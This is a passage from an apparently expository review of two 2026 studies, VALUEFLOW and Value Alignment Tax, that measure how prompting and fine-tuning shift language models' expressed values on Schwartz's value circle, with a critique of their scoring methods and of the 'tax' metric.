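*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten models with 500 questions. Each prompt told a model to answer as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects one of 32 targets, including Schwartz's values and various rights and duties. Another model, Gemma 3 27B, then ranked each answer among five reference texts of known strength. The researchers preferred rankings because direct ratings were unstable. Models disagreed with each other on whether a text supported or opposed a value for 48% of texts when they rated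 them, and for 29% when they ranked them.

A statistical model then turns the rankings into scores. For two texts with strengths a and b, the probability that the first one ranks higher is

P = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

so a text that is stronger by one unit should win about 73% of the time. The researchers then convert the strengths to a scale from −10 to 10. They fit each value separately, and warn that the scores are not comparable across values. A model with 6 on security and 4 on hedonism does not necessarily put security first. The scores can show that a value has moved, but they do not form a value profile in Schwartz's sense.

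How far a value moved depended on the model and on the value. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet changed little, especially when the prompt told them to reject benevolence or universalism. Grok-4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 changed most, though Gemma was also the judge. Conformity hardly moved in either direction. Hedonism rose on request but resisted falling, while security mostly fell, because the models already endorsed it strongly and had little room to go higher. The circle predicts none of these differences. It does better when several values move at once:

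| Targets | Typical result | Did the circle predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar values | The effects roughly added up | Yes |
| Two opposed values | One gave way to the other | The trade-off, but not which value won |
| Universalism strongly up, benevolence strongly down | Benevolence moved back towards neutral | Yes, because they are neighbours |
| Universalism strongly up, conformity slightly up | Conformity could fall | Only weakly, because they are little more than a right angle apart |

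In tests with five values at once, the value with the strongest positive target largely determined the outcome. The models probably learned from their training text which values go together in people, as Rozen and colleagues' experiment with assigned values suggested. The source of the pattern hardly matters to a developer, since the side effects occur either way. But the evidence is mainly about prompts. Kim and colleagues gained only limited control when they tried to steer models through their internal activations instead.

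They also used value scores to predict how 22 demographic groups in the United States answer opinion questions. They built a profile for each group from 5% of the data and put it in the prompt. Compared with prompts that gave only the group's name, the profiles raised average accuracy from 56.6% to 59.1% for Qwen3, from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4, and from 56.8% to 59.1% for GLM-4. Some results got worse, such as Phi-4's accuracy for regions, which fell from 60.3% to 57.2%. The profiles also contained information from the group's real answers that the simpler prompts lacked, so some of the gain may have little to do with values. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the group's most common answer, so a system could score perfectly without predicting any of the less common answers.

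*Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) tests more directly how changing one value in a model affects its other values. It uses 264 everyday scenes, each with actions that express or suppress one of 56 specific values, such as pouring plenty of syrup on one's pancakes to express hedonism. Four models rated the actions on a five-point scale, before and after a prompt with two, four or eight examples of the desired behaviour. The prompts were meant to strengthen security and to weaken power, stimulation and hedonism. Chen and Shen then combined the ratings into scores from −1 to 1 for each of Schwartz's ten values.

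The targets moved by very different amounts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite shifted by up to 0.83 on hedonism and DeepSeek-V3.2 by only 0.02 to 0.08 on security, while GPT-4o-mini moved the wrong way on stimulation. Two kinds of further training on the small model Qwen3 4B had little effect on power. Training on pairs of better and worse answers shifted it by 0.125 at best. Training on examples alone shifted it by 0.029 at best and moved it the wrong way at four of six checkpoints.

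To measure side effects, the researchers correlated the changes in every pair of values across the samples. Their overall "tax" is

tax = √( sum of squared correlations / number of values )

and it ranged from 0.09 to 0.15 in the prompting experiments. Each value's correlation with itself is 1, which would push the tax to at least 1, so these figures must leave those correlations out. That leaves 90 correlations among ten values, and a tax of 0.12 then means that their typical size is only about .04. The tax also hardly depended on how far the target moved. With four examples, DeepSeek had a tax of 0.10 both when security moved by 0.02 and when hedonism moved by 0.42. Much of the tax could therefore be background variation, which researchers could measure by comparing two runs without any steering.

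The word "tax" is also questionable, because the measure treats every joint movement of values as undesirable, whether or not it is. The name makes sense if a developer wants to change one value and leave everything else alone. But if the developer wants a model with humanlike priorities, neighbouring values should move together. A model whose values all moved independently would then be a failure, yet its tax would be close to zero.

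Chen and Shen say that the tax recovers Schwartz's circle, because the values with the highest tax, often including conformity, tradition and security, are next to one another. But three values chosen at random from ten would be neighbours on the circle one time in twelve, and a high tax shows that a value changes when others do, but not which others. The strongest links often connected distant parts of the circle, which fits Schwartz's theory only if those values moved in opposite directions. A proper test would check, as psychologists do with human answers, whether the correlation between changes in two values falls steadily as the angle between them grows.
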